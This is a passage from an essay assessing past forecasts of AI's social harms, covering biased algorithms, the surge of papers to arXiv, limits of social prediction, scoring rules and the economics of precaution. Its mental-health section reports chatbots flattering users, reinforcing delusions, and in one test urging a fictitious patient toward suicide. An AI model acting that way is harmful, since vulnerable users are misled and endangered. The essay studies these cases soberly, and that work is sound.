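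Elsewhere, serious harm occurred while the literature was growing. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues showed that software that helped American hospitals select patients for extra care underestimated the needs of Black patients. It predicted costs instead of illness, and hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, with the help of a model that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Harsh rules and the conduct of officials caused much of the harm, but researchers had described the kind of bias found in the model.

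Low adoption is a rival explanation wherever harm has been modest. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, organisations still mostly use older statistical methods for such decisions, and a machine-learning system that nobody uses discriminates against nobody. (Older methods can discriminate too, but they were not what most of the newer warnings were about.)

To test Lazar's claim properly, researchers would need to audit a random sample of systems every few years and compare fields where warnings were prominent with fields where they were not. Company records showing why managers cancelled or changed a product would also help. Little of this evidence exists. New York City has required employers since 2023 to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools, but when Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers, they found only 18 audits. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers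 their tool, so a missing audit doesn't show whether an employer broke the law. The original warning proved correct, and people's response to it probably reduced the harm in some products. The size of that reduction is unknown, partly because the forecasters rarely said how much harm they expected.

### Chatbots and mental health

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1976 that brief contact with ELIZA, a simple chatbot he had built a decade earlier, could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Early forecasts about modern language models were milder. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger et al., December 2021) described 21 risks. One was that people would treat a human-sounding system as human, and so rely on it too much or use it unsafely. Another was harmful advice. The paper cited a test in which a medical chatbot built on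 GPT-3 told a fictitious patient to kill themselves.

"Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models", published in December 2021, about a year before ChatGPT, lists 21 risks and holds up well. But none of them covers flattery or emotional dependence. The paper warns mainly that users would trust a system that was wrong, not that companies would tune a system to agree with users, as OpenAI did by accident in April 2025. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard came closer in August 2023, when he suggested in an editorial that chatbots might fuel delusions in people prone to psychosis. Newspapers and doctors began to describe such cases in 2025, some in people with no known history of psychosis.

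Forecasting the size of the harm would have required knowing how many people would use chatbots, and for what. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by economists and OpenAI staff, found that 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. But users were sending more than 2.5 billion messages a day, so nearly 50 million a day were on those subjects.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. These figures measure distress among users, not harm caused by the chatbot. In a US government survey, about 5% of adults say they have seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any product with 800 million users will have many who are in crisis.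 Talking to the chatbot may help some of them.

There is little strong evidence on whether AI causes these harms. In a four-week trial with 981 people, researchers from MIT and OpenAI found that those who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the topics, but not the amount of use, so people who were already lonely may have chatted more.

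Court cases may eventually reveal more. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI points to its "industry-leading age-specific protections". Nobody has yet proved these claims. Lawyers choose the most shocking cases, so even a win for the states would not show how common the harm is.

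The forecasts were therefore right about the kind of harm, and Østergaard was also right about part of the mechanism. They didn't specify how large the harm would be or when it would occur, so nobody can judge their accuracy on those points. Most of this harm is individual rather than systemic in the sense used here, because a chatbot can reinforce one person's delusion whether or not anyone else uses it.

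### The flood of scientific papers

On 1 October 2026, arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, limited everyone to two submissions a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), calls the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose in October, to 42,152 according to Times Higher Education, so most of the growth evidently had not come from a few people each posting dozens of papers.

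Forecasters had mostly worried about fakes. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed fraudulent academic essays among the possible misuses. When Meta released Galactica, a language model for science, in November 2022, critics warned of convincing but false papers, and Meta withdrew the public demonstration within three days. Both warnings were reasonable, but arXiv's problem is that it receives more papers with little substance than people can check, and such papers may be entirely correct and honest.

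Forecasts from before 2023 that machine-written submissions would overwhelm publications open to anyone are hard to find. A clear sign of the problem came in February 2023, when the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld stopped taking submissions after receiving about 500 machine-written stories in under three weeks, alongside 700 genuine ones. Like arXiv, Clarkesworld accepted work from anybody and relied on the effort of writing to limit the number of submissions. Spence's signaling theory supports the same concern, since editors can also take the months spent writing a paper as evidence that somebody thought the idea was worth the time.

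Direct evidence has since come from *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025), which found that researchers who seemed to have adopted language models went on to post about a third more papers on arXiv. It also found that polished writing had become a poorer guide to quality. AI is therefore a credible cause of much of the growth, but a one-third increase among its users cannot by itself double the total. Newer models may have a larger effect than those studied, and more people are writing papers. Forecasters mostly failed to predict the flood of papers.

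### Where the forecasters were right and wrong

| Forecast | Kind of harm | Size | Timing | Main users | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of GPT-2 (2019) | Right | Too high for GPT-2 | Three or four years early | Partly right | False alarm for GPT-2, hit for later models |
| Political deception with GPT-3 (2020) | Right, but not the most common | Too high | Early | Mostly wrong | Missed the importance of spam and role-play |
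| AI deepfakes in the 2024 elections | Right | Too high | Early | Mostly wrong | Largely a false alarm |
| Voters losing interest in accuracy (2026) | Unknown | Not stated | "Long term" | Not stated | Too vague to score so far |
| Biased algorithms (2016) | Right | Not stated | Not stated | Right | Hit, probably in part self-defeating |
| Chatbots harming mental health (2021 and 2023) | Right | Not stated | Not stated | Partly right | Hit on the kind of harm |
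| Fake scientific papers (2020 and 2022) | Partly right | Not stated | Not stated | Mostly wrong | Missed the flood of thin papers |

Forecasters did best at predicting which kinds of harm would occur, but this is also the easiest thing to predict. A list of 21 risks will usually include at least one that occurs, and forecasters aren't penalized for those that don't, though a fair score would count them too.

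The forecasts were much less accurate about size and timing, when they gave either. The three that implied a size were all too high, as was the popular reading of Frey and Osborne's estimate for jobs. These cases are weak evidence that warnings about AI are generally exaggerated, because three of them concern political deception or fake text and share much of the same reasoning. There was also hardly any warning of the flood of papers, and few people in 2021 would have guessed that over a million users a week would show signs of suicidal planning in conversations with a chatbot.

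Forecasters repeatedly misjudged who would misuse AI. They expected propagandists and hostile states, but the misuse came largely from campaign consultants, academics seeking more publications, and people selling pills. Public debate about deepfakes in 2019 similarly focused on elections, but the company Deeptrace found that year that 96% of deepfake videos online were pornographic. People later used Grok to make sexual images as well.

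One explanation is that making text and images easier to produce matters most where the effort had been holding people back. Effort had limited spam, fake reviews, cover letters and scientific papers. Propagandists already had plenty of material but were short of people willing to believe it, as the sceptics argued in October 2023. A forecaster could identify what currently limits each possible misuse and expect a large increase only where the limit is effort. This rule fits most of these cases, though not mental health at all, but it is easy to find a rule that fits seven cases whose outcomes are known.

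## How far social change can be forecast

Forecasters of AI's harms have mostly been right about the kind of harm and wrong about its size and timing. It is unclear whether better forecasters could have avoided these errors. Three obstacles can cause them: forecasters may lack knowledge that somebody could collect, the outcome may depend on differences too small to measure in advance, and people may change their behaviour when they hear the forecast. Research can do much about missing knowledge but may do little about small differences. Most of the evidence on these two obstacles comes from studies unrelated to AI.

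### Missing knowledge

The Fragile Families study has followed thousands of children born in large US cities around the year 2000. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) used the study to test how well anyone could predict life outcomes from good data. They gave researchers 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. Participants could train their models on the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes they had withheld. Valid predictions came from 160 teams.

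The organisers measured accuracy with

*R² = 1 − (squared errors of the predictions) / (squared errors from predicting the average for everyone)*,

adding up the errors over all the families. A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and one that is no better than the average scores 0. The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and at most 0.06 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with only four variables, three of them facts about the mother when the child was born, did almost as well. The teams' predictions were also closer to one another than to the truth, so a cleverer method would probably not have helped much.

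To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families. The best model had predicted a grade average of 3.15 for a boy they call Charles, who got 1.75. He attended an online school and worked that term in the basement, where he often played video games. A girl they call Bella began to struggle after her father died. Both events happened after the last data the teams could use. Lundberg and colleagues call the resulting error irreducible, because no algorithm can tell apart two children whose data are identical. They distinguish it from learning error, which a better algorithm or more training cases could reduce.

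Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, point out that an "irreducible" error is irreducible only with a given set of data. A survey of the same children at 14 might have recorded the death of Bella's father. Yan and Rahal argue that nobody can know how close a field is to the true limit of prediction, because nobody knows what researchers will be able to measure in future. They seem to be right, but someone who has to make a forecast this year can use only the data available now.

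Researchers can sometimes estimate how much of the error in a forecast is due to chance. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026), 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some trained their models on official records of about four million people, and others on a survey of about a thousand.

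| Best model | Share of actual parents it identified | Share of its predicted parents who had a child |
|---|---|---|
| Official records | 64% | 55% |
| Survey | 66% | 91% |

The two samples differed in how common births were, but the survey model also did better when Sivak and colleagues tested both models on the same people. Its advantage seems to have come largely from a question about whether people wanted a child, and when. A model using only the answer to this question beat most of the survey models the teams submitted. Sivak and colleagues also simulated the role of luck in conception and pregnancy, and estimated that if luck were the only source of error, a model could still identify between 83% and 99% of parents, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. Such luck therefore explains only part of the error.

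More data of the same kind hardly helped once a model had records of about 100,000 people. Forecasters of AI's effects on jobs may face a similar limit, because their exposure scores include detailed information about tasks but none about what employers intend to do. Asking employers might improve the forecasts more than refining the scores would, since businesses' stated plans predicted fairly well how many would be using AI a few months later.

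### Sensitivity to small differences

People rarely see the same piece of history happen more than once. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, arranged such a repetition on a website, often called the Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how many earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song began with no downloads.

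The eight worlds had the same songs and the same kind of visitors, but they produced different hits. The song "Lockdown" ranked 26th among the visitors who chose independently, but it came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In a second experiment, the researchers listed the songs in order of popularity, which made other people's choices more conspicuous. The gap between hits and failures grew, and hits became harder to predict.

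Salganik and his co-authors conclude that knowing more about the songs or the visitors could not remove this unpredictability. Yan and Rahal could reply that someone who knew exactly who would arrive first, and in what mood, might have predicted the hits. That may be true in principle, but one mistake about an early visitor could spoil the prediction. Granovetter's model of 100 firms was just as sensitive to the attitude of a single firm.

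In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016), Martin, Hofman and colleagues tried to measure how much such small errors matter. They first used 852 million tweets from February 2015 to predict how often other users would share a link. Their best model explained less than half of the variation (*R²* = 0.48). How widely people had shared earlier tweets by the user who posted the link predicted the result almost as well as all the other information combined.

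They then simulated a network of seven million users, in which they knew how contagious each post was and who had posted it first. When all posts were equally contagious, the best possible *R²* was about 0.93. It fell to 0.60 when contagiousness varied by 15% between posts, apparently because more contagious posts were much less predictable. In another simulation, the forecaster had only an estimate of how contagious the posts were. Raising the typical error in that estimate from 20% to 30% cut *R²* from 0.8 to below 0.6. The simulated network is far simpler than a society, so the exact figures don't carry over, but they show that a modest error can make a forecast much less accurate when people copy one another.

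Forecasts get much better once the process has begun. Martin and colleagues note that a film's first weekend is a good guide to its total takings. They call using this information "peeking" and exclude it from their tests, because it comes too late to help anyone decide which film to make. Early takings are still useful for deciding how many cinemas should show the film next month, and a developer that releases a system in stages can similarly use early results to decide how widely to release it next.

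### Reactions to the forecast

The Music Lab's download counts were true, but false ones can also change what people do. *Leading the Herd Astray* reports an experiment with 12,207 participants in which researchers reversed the popularity figures, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real. The very best songs recovered in the long run, so people still followed their own taste to some extent.

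A published forecast can influence people in the same way, or it can lead them to act in ways that make it wrong, as the warnings about biased algorithms may partly have done. But a forecaster who knows how people will react can often allow for the reaction, as the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954.

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose that 60% of employers would stop reading cover letters if nobody published a forecast, but that job sites respond to a published forecast by checking who wrote the letters, and check more if the forecast is more alarming. If a forecast of *f*% means that *60 − 0.5f*% of employers stop reading, a forecast of 60% would be wrong, because only 30% would stop. A forecast of 40% would be right, because 60 − 0.5 × 40 is 40. The 0.5 is hard to estimate because researchers have little experience of measuring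 how whole industries respond to warnings, so for now people's reactions are mostly one more thing that forecasters don't know.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Anyone comparing forecasters needs a way to score probabilities. Forecasters are well calibrated if events to which they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures overall accuracy. It is the average of *(p − y)²* over all the forecasts, where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

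Suppose three forecasters consider the same ten possible harms, of which three occur:

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30% for all ten | Yes | 0.21 |
| Ben | 60% for five, including the three that occur, and 0% for the rest | Yes | 0.12 |
| Cara | 90% for the same five as Ben, and 0% for the rest | No | 0.165 |

Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. Ana's are perfectly calibrated but do not help anyone choose which harm to prepare for. Cara's are more useful, although she is overconfident because only three of the five harms she rated likely occur. Most warnings about AI's social harms cannot get either kind of score because they came without probabilities.

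### The record of experts

The best-known test of expert forecasts is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about 20 years, Tetlock collected some 82,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented on politics or economics for a living. Events they considered impossible or nearly impossible happened 15% of the time, and more than a quarter of the events they considered certain did not happen. Overall, the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. Their accuracy declined towards chance for events about five years away.

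Tetlock later helped to run forecasting tournaments for a US intelligence research agency and found that some people, whom he called superforecasters, did consistently well. But most of the questions concerned well-defined events within about a year, such as whether a treaty would be signed by June. The question of how AI will affect trust in the news is much less well defined and has no such deadline.

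*Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, 2023) describes two tournaments on forecasting slower social changes. Teams of social scientists received several years of monthly US data on 12 measures, including life satisfaction, political polarization and racial bias. In the first tournament, 86 teams forecast the 12 months from May 2020. In the second, 120 teams forecast the last six of those months using newer data. Grossmann and colleagues compared the forecasts with three simple methods: using the historical average, extending a straight line, and assuming that changes would be as random as in the past.

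In the first tournament, the scientists clearly beat all three methods on only one of 12 measures. In the second, they did so on five, but their forecasts of polarization had about twice the error of a straight-line forecast. The researchers also asked 802 members of the public to make the first set of forecasts. The scientists were more accurate than the public on four measures and no better on the other eight.

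The pandemic made this an unusually hard year to forecast. It was also a fair test of forecasting when something new disrupts old trends, a problem that forecasters of AI's effects also face. Teams did better if they used past data, kept their models simple or had published research on the subject. About half used no data at all and relied on theory or intuition. Teams' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

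Forecasts of new technology have a somewhat similar record. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) asked a panel of technologists and futurists to rate the list, and they judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker that examined the same list, considers the method reasonable. If "very likely" means at least 80%, Kahn and Wiener were badly calibrated. But in computing and communications, about 80% of their forecasts were right. By the 1960s, computers had been getting cheaper and more powerful for years, so forecasters could extend the trend.

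*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) examined American predictions of new technologies and their effects. Fewer than half of all the predictions had come true or were on their way to doing so, and predictions of effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of technical change. Experts in the technology being forecast did no better than other people.

### Capabilities and social effects

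Recent forecasts of AI's capabilities have often been too low. In mid-2021, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned skilled forecasters to predict AI models' scores on two tests. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters expected the best model to answer 13% of a set of competition maths problems correctly by June 2022, and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. The best model scored 50%. On a broad test of knowledge, they expected 57% and the best model scored 68%. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress in maths than they did. His forecasts for the following year were much better, and both results fell near the middle of his predicted ranges.

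The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked superforecasters and subject experts about risks to humanity and some nearer-term events. By the time the institute published early results in 2025, AI had reached very high scores on three tests and won a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given these four outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. For the Olympiad alone, the probabilities were 2.3% and 8.6%. Those two forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, where lower is better and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

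Planned Obsolescence reports that both groups also expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. But the forecasters overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in removing carbon dioxide from the air. Those who did well on the early questions did not have noticeably different views about the long-term risks, so the results are little help in judging whose estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe is best.

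People who underestimated AI's capabilities did not necessarily underestimate its harms. Fears about deepfakes in the 2024 elections were exaggerated, even though the models were good enough to make them. Someone who correctly forecast in 2021 how well models would write would still not have known who would misuse them or for what.

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began repeatedly surveying a panel of several hundred experts about AI. In one early round, the panel's median forecast was that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, compared with about 4% in late 2024. The outcomes of such forecasts will help to show whether experts are as cautious about adoption as they were about test scores.

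### Language models as forecasters

Language models can also make forecasts, but more capable models do not always make better ones. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, May 2026) reported an exception for quantities that grow faster and faster until something stops them, such as infections in an epidemic. The researchers asked 29 models for a range of possible values, including one that the model estimated the true figure had only a 10% chance of exceeding. They scored the whole range with a measure that amounts to adding up Brier scores for every possible threshold.

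When tested on measles records from American states from 1928 to 1962, more capable models forecast better two weeks ahead but worse 20 weeks ahead. The correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.64 at two weeks and −0.41 at 20 weeks. It was also negative for COVID-19 infections, US house prices after 2005 and hyperinflation. More capable models did better on artificial data that grew in a straight line before a crash, so a sudden reversal alone was not enough to cause the problem.

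The more capable models were better at spotting accelerating growth, so they raised their highest estimates. When growth stopped, those estimates were much too high. In its forecast of Brazilian prices for the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might end the inflation but still followed the trend. Its middle estimate was about seven million times too high. Telling the models what the numbers represented reversed the pattern for COVID-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation.

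Merrill and colleagues chose three of the four real examples because they knew that growth had ended, so the examples exaggerate how often a forecaster would meet the problem. The measles records don't have this flaw because they include nearly every usable season. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most capable model in the study, but several generations have followed it, and newer models may do better.

In a simulated strategy game, the more capable models were better at yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country's treasury would grow, but worse at giving a range for its size many turns later. An ordinary forecasting test would not have revealed this weakness. It matters for forecasting AI's social effects because the use of a new product often accelerates before it levels off. A model might reliably predict whether more businesses will use AI in three years and still be far off on how many. Human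 forecasters made the opposite mistake with AI's test scores by underestimating their growth. Always expecting fast growth to continue would have worked well for those scores but very badly for house prices in 2006.

### Chains of uncertain steps

A forecast of a systemic harm usually depends on several things happening in turn. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI agents become able to do most of a junior accountant's work within five years. If they do, there is a 60% chance that most firms use them for it. If most firms do, there is a 50% chance of a serious shortage of experienced accountants later. The chance of the harm coming about in this way is

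*0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24*.

The whole chain is improbable even though no single step is. Errors in the estimates for each step also compound. If each probability could be ten percentage points too high or too low, the result could be anywhere from 14% to 38%. If the forecaster knew for certain that the agents would be capable enough, the result would rise only from 24% to 30%. Even a perfect forecast of AI's capabilities would therefore leave most of the uncertainty, which may be partly why Wise found effects harder to predict than inventions.

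The calculation can also make a forecast too low. The 60% must be the chance of wide use assuming the agents are capable. A forecaster who instead uses the overall chance of wide use, 48% (0.8 × 0.6), counts the doubt about capability twice and gets 19%. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and pointed out that a 50% chance at each would give him about a 2% chance overall. Trump won the nomination, and a candidate who survives the early stages is probably stronger than he seemed, so his estimated chances at the later ones should go up.

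Almost any event looks improbable when divided into enough steps. The chain also covers only one route to the harm. Firms might stop training junior accountants because they expect capable agents that never arrive, and the shortage would still follow. Since 24% is the probability of one route, the overall probability of the harm is at least that high.

### Broad tendencies and conditional claims

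Defenders of social forecasting can reply that all this concerns particular outcomes, and that a regulator rarely needs to know which child will fail at school or which song will be a hit. Martin and colleagues cite good evidence for this reply. An earlier model of Twitter explained only about a third of the variation between individual tweets, but on average its predictions matched the actual numbers almost perfectly, with an *R²* of about 0.98.

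Averages are easier to forecast than individual outcomes. Suppose each of a million people independently has a 15% chance of having a child in the next three years. Nobody can predict with much confidence who will have one, but the number who do will almost certainly be between 149,000 and 151,000, because individual differences from the average cancel out.

Individual differences cancel out only if people don't influence one another much. Systemic harms arise from that influence, so averaging over more people may not help. In the Music Lab, thousands more visitors would not have made the same song win in all eight worlds. A recession can also make millions of people put off having children at once, and then the forecast of 150,000 would be wrong by far more than a thousand.

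Some tendencies remain predictable even where people copy one another. Salganik, Dodds and Watts could not have known which song would win, but in both of their experiments, success was more unequal in all eight worlds than among visitors who chose independently. One could therefore reliably forecast that the gap between hits and failures would grow if people could see what others had chosen. Like the forecast about cover letters, this one was conditional and rested on a known mechanism.

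Such claims leave out how large the effect will be and often when it will come, both of which a decision-maker wants to know. In an example from Yan and Rahal, it is usually harder to predict when someone will have a child than whether they will.

A claim can be so broad that no evidence would count against it. The claim about the songs could be tested because the researchers had a measure of inequality and a group of visitors to compare with. "AI will weaken trust" has neither. "In countries where most people use AI to write messages, fewer people will say in surveys that they trust a stranger's email than said so five years earlier" is still a broad forecast, but the surveys could show it to be false.

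## What an uncertain early warning can justify

Someone deciding whether to release a system needs to know whether harm is likely enough, and bad enough, to justify a precaution despite its drawbacks. They don't need to know that the system will cause harm, so even a kind of early warning that is usually wrong can give them enough information to decide.

Suppose that 10% of AI systems of some type cause a certain harm. Experts warn about 70% of these harmful systems, but also about 20% of the harmless ones. For 1,000 systems, that gives:

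| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful systems | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Harmless systems | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| All systems | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |
| Chance of harm | 28% | 4% | 10% |

Nearly three-quarters of the warnings are false alarms, but a warning still raises the chance of harm from 10% to 28%. If a precaution would prevent the whole loss, it pays whenever

*cost of precaution < 0.28 × loss*.

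After a warning, it is worth spending up to $28 million to avoid a loss of $100 million. If the precaution would prevent only half the loss, the limit is $14 million.

Systems without a warning still have a 4% chance of causing harm, so a precaution that costs less than $4 million is worth taking with or without a warning. A precaution that costs more than $28 million is not worth taking in either case. The warning affects the right decision only when the cost is between these figures.

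Suppose the precaution costs $15 million per system. Without warnings, the best policy is to do nothing and accept an average loss of $10 million per system. With warnings, a regulator can take the precaution only for the 250 systems that received one, which costs an average of $3.75 million across all 1,000 systems. The 30 harmful systems that nobody warned about add another $3 million to that average, bringing it to $6.75 million. The warnings therefore save about a third of the loss, even though most of them are false.

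### What the calculation leaves out

Nobody has these percentages for AI's social harms, and the result depends heavily on the first one, the share of systems that cause the harm. If that share is 2% instead of 10%, a warning means only a 7% chance of harm, and if it is 30%, the chance is 60%. Two regulators who agree about how reliable the warnings are could therefore still disagree about whether to take a precaution that costs 15% of the loss.

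The table also sorts systems into harmful and harmless, as the economist Talbot Page did with chemicals in the 1970s. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, consider this a useful way to show that society should balance the consequences of both kinds of error, but note that real problems rarely fit into two categories. A system might do a little harm to many people, and the calculation then needs a probability for each possible size of loss.

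A precaution can deprive people of benefits. In the late 1960s, worries about irradiated food led US regulators to stop approving new uses of irradiation, which kills bacteria in meat and other foods. They resumed in the 1980s, after reviews had found such food safe. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* cites a US Department of Agriculture estimate that the benefits of irradiation were 2.2 to 2.8 times its costs. But better hygiene might have prevented many of the illnesses that irradiation prevents, so it is hard to say how much harm the delay did.

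Irreversible losses deserve extra weight. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that if better information is coming, it can be worth giving up some expected benefit to avoid an irreversible step. This does not always favor caution, because some precautions, such as vaccination, are also irreversible.

The people who pay for a precaution are often not the ones it protects. Kolt, a legal scholar, argues in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024) that AI developers have little incentive to install adequate safeguards because they don't bear the cost of diffuse harm to society. A developer that would bear only 1% of the $100 million loss has a financial reason to spend at most $280,000 to prevent a 28% chance of harm. Kolt also wants cost-benefit analyses of AI rules to give more weight to the worst outcomes. That seems sensible for irreversible harms, but the extra weight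 needs a limit, since anyone can imagine a terrible outcome for almost any decision, including a decision to regulate.

### How common false alarms are

Critics of precaution often say that it leads governments to regulate dangers that don't exist. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, collected 88 cases that somebody had described in this way and judged that only four really were false alarms. Hansen and Tickner's later account lists all 88, which divide as follows:

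| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The remedy would have created another risk | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The 88 cases in the review are accusations of false alarm, not a sample of warnings, and most came from only four works. The review therefore shows how often the accusers were right by a strict standard, but not that fewer than 5% of warnings are false alarms. To count as a false alarm, a case had to involve actual regulation and at least "high confidence" in later evidence that the risk did not exist.

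That standard excludes the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, since health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. The claim was still a false alarm in the ordinary sense, and it did harm because fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. Across the 28 real risks, the 11 unregulated cases and the four false alarms, the share of false alarms is between 9% and 35%, depending on how many of the 11 were false. At least one of the 11 was a real risk, the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

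The number of real risks may also be too high. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the reviewers counted some highly uncertain risks as real. For example, he says they treated assumptions about how much contaminated soil children swallow as evidence of harm from dioxin. The list partly supports his objection, because its real risks include monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that food regulators generally consider safe in normal amounts. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, but are confident that genuine false alarms are rare.

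The sociologist Allan Mazur started from a better sample, 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that an earlier researcher had already listed. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book of the same name, he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 (42%) false alarms. Warnings from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were right more often than warnings from officials or campaigners. The amount of press coverage made no difference to whether a warning was right.

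Even so, 58% of Mazur's warnings were right, about twice the share in the invented example. Warnings about AI's social effects may not be right as often. Mazur's cases were about health, where scientists can test a substance on animals or compare patients, and people were already using many of the products. A forecast about a system that nobody has used yet is based on much less evidence.

One of Hansen's four false alarms shows that a warning can be wrong and still worth acting on. In January 1976, a new strain of flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, one of whom died. The strain resembled the virus that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919, and every new strain scientists had seen before had been followed by a major epidemic. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and officials suspended the programme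 in December, after reports that the vaccine might cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By then, about 40 million people had been vaccinated.

Including compensation and legal fees, the programme cost roughly $225 million. The 1957 flu pandemic had killed about 70,000 people in the United States and cost the country about $7 billion. If vaccination could have prevented a repeat, a pandemic risk above about 3% was enough to justify the expense, even without putting a price on the deaths. This calculation leaves out the people the vaccine harmed, but they were few compared with 70,000. Hansen and Tickner likewise think the decision was far from obviously wrong, even in hindsight.

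### Decisions that are easy to correct

One member of the committee that advised on the vaccine had suggested making it and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. That is close to David Collingridge's remedy for his own dilemma, which is to choose technologies and policies that people can still change once they know the effects. A decision is easy to correct if people would notice a mistake soon, could reverse it cheaply and would lose little in the meantime.

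Collingridge considered nuclear power a bad choice by this standard, because reactors are large and expensive, take many years to build and need an industry of their own. A chatbot looks much better, since OpenAI needed only about a day to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o. But the changes users make around a system can be much harder to reverse than changes to the system itself.

Suppose an accounting firm wants to replace its trainees with AI. It could close its training scheme or keep a small one, which costs $2 million more. If a shortage of experienced accountants follows, rebuilding the scheme from nothing would cost $15 million, whereas expanding the small one would cost $4 million. The small scheme saves $11 million if there is a shortage, so it is worth keeping if the chance of one is above 2/11, or about 18%. If a warning raises the firm's estimate of that chance from 10% to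 28%, the firm should keep the small scheme instead of closing it.

A choice that can be corrected later is not always the best one. If a harm spreads faster than people can respond, keeping options open may be no better than doing nothing. Some of the flu experts reportedly rejected a stockpile because distributing the vaccine would take too long. In 1957, doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before massive outbreaks began.

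Precautions need to be easy to correct. Hansen and Tickner recommend that regulators plan from the start to re-examine their decisions, and suggest that false alarms may do less lasting harm because over-regulation "can be quickly caught". Their own cases don't support this well. For example, Congress required a cancer warning on products containing saccharin in 1977 and did not repeal it until 2000. A rule that expires unless renewed would put the work on those who want to keep it.

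### Choosing warning signs in advance

People can react faster if they have agreed beforehand what to watch for. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose a way to do this, named after the birds that coal miners took underground to detect poisonous gas:

1. Experts name milestones on the way to some major effect of AI, such as damage to a political system.
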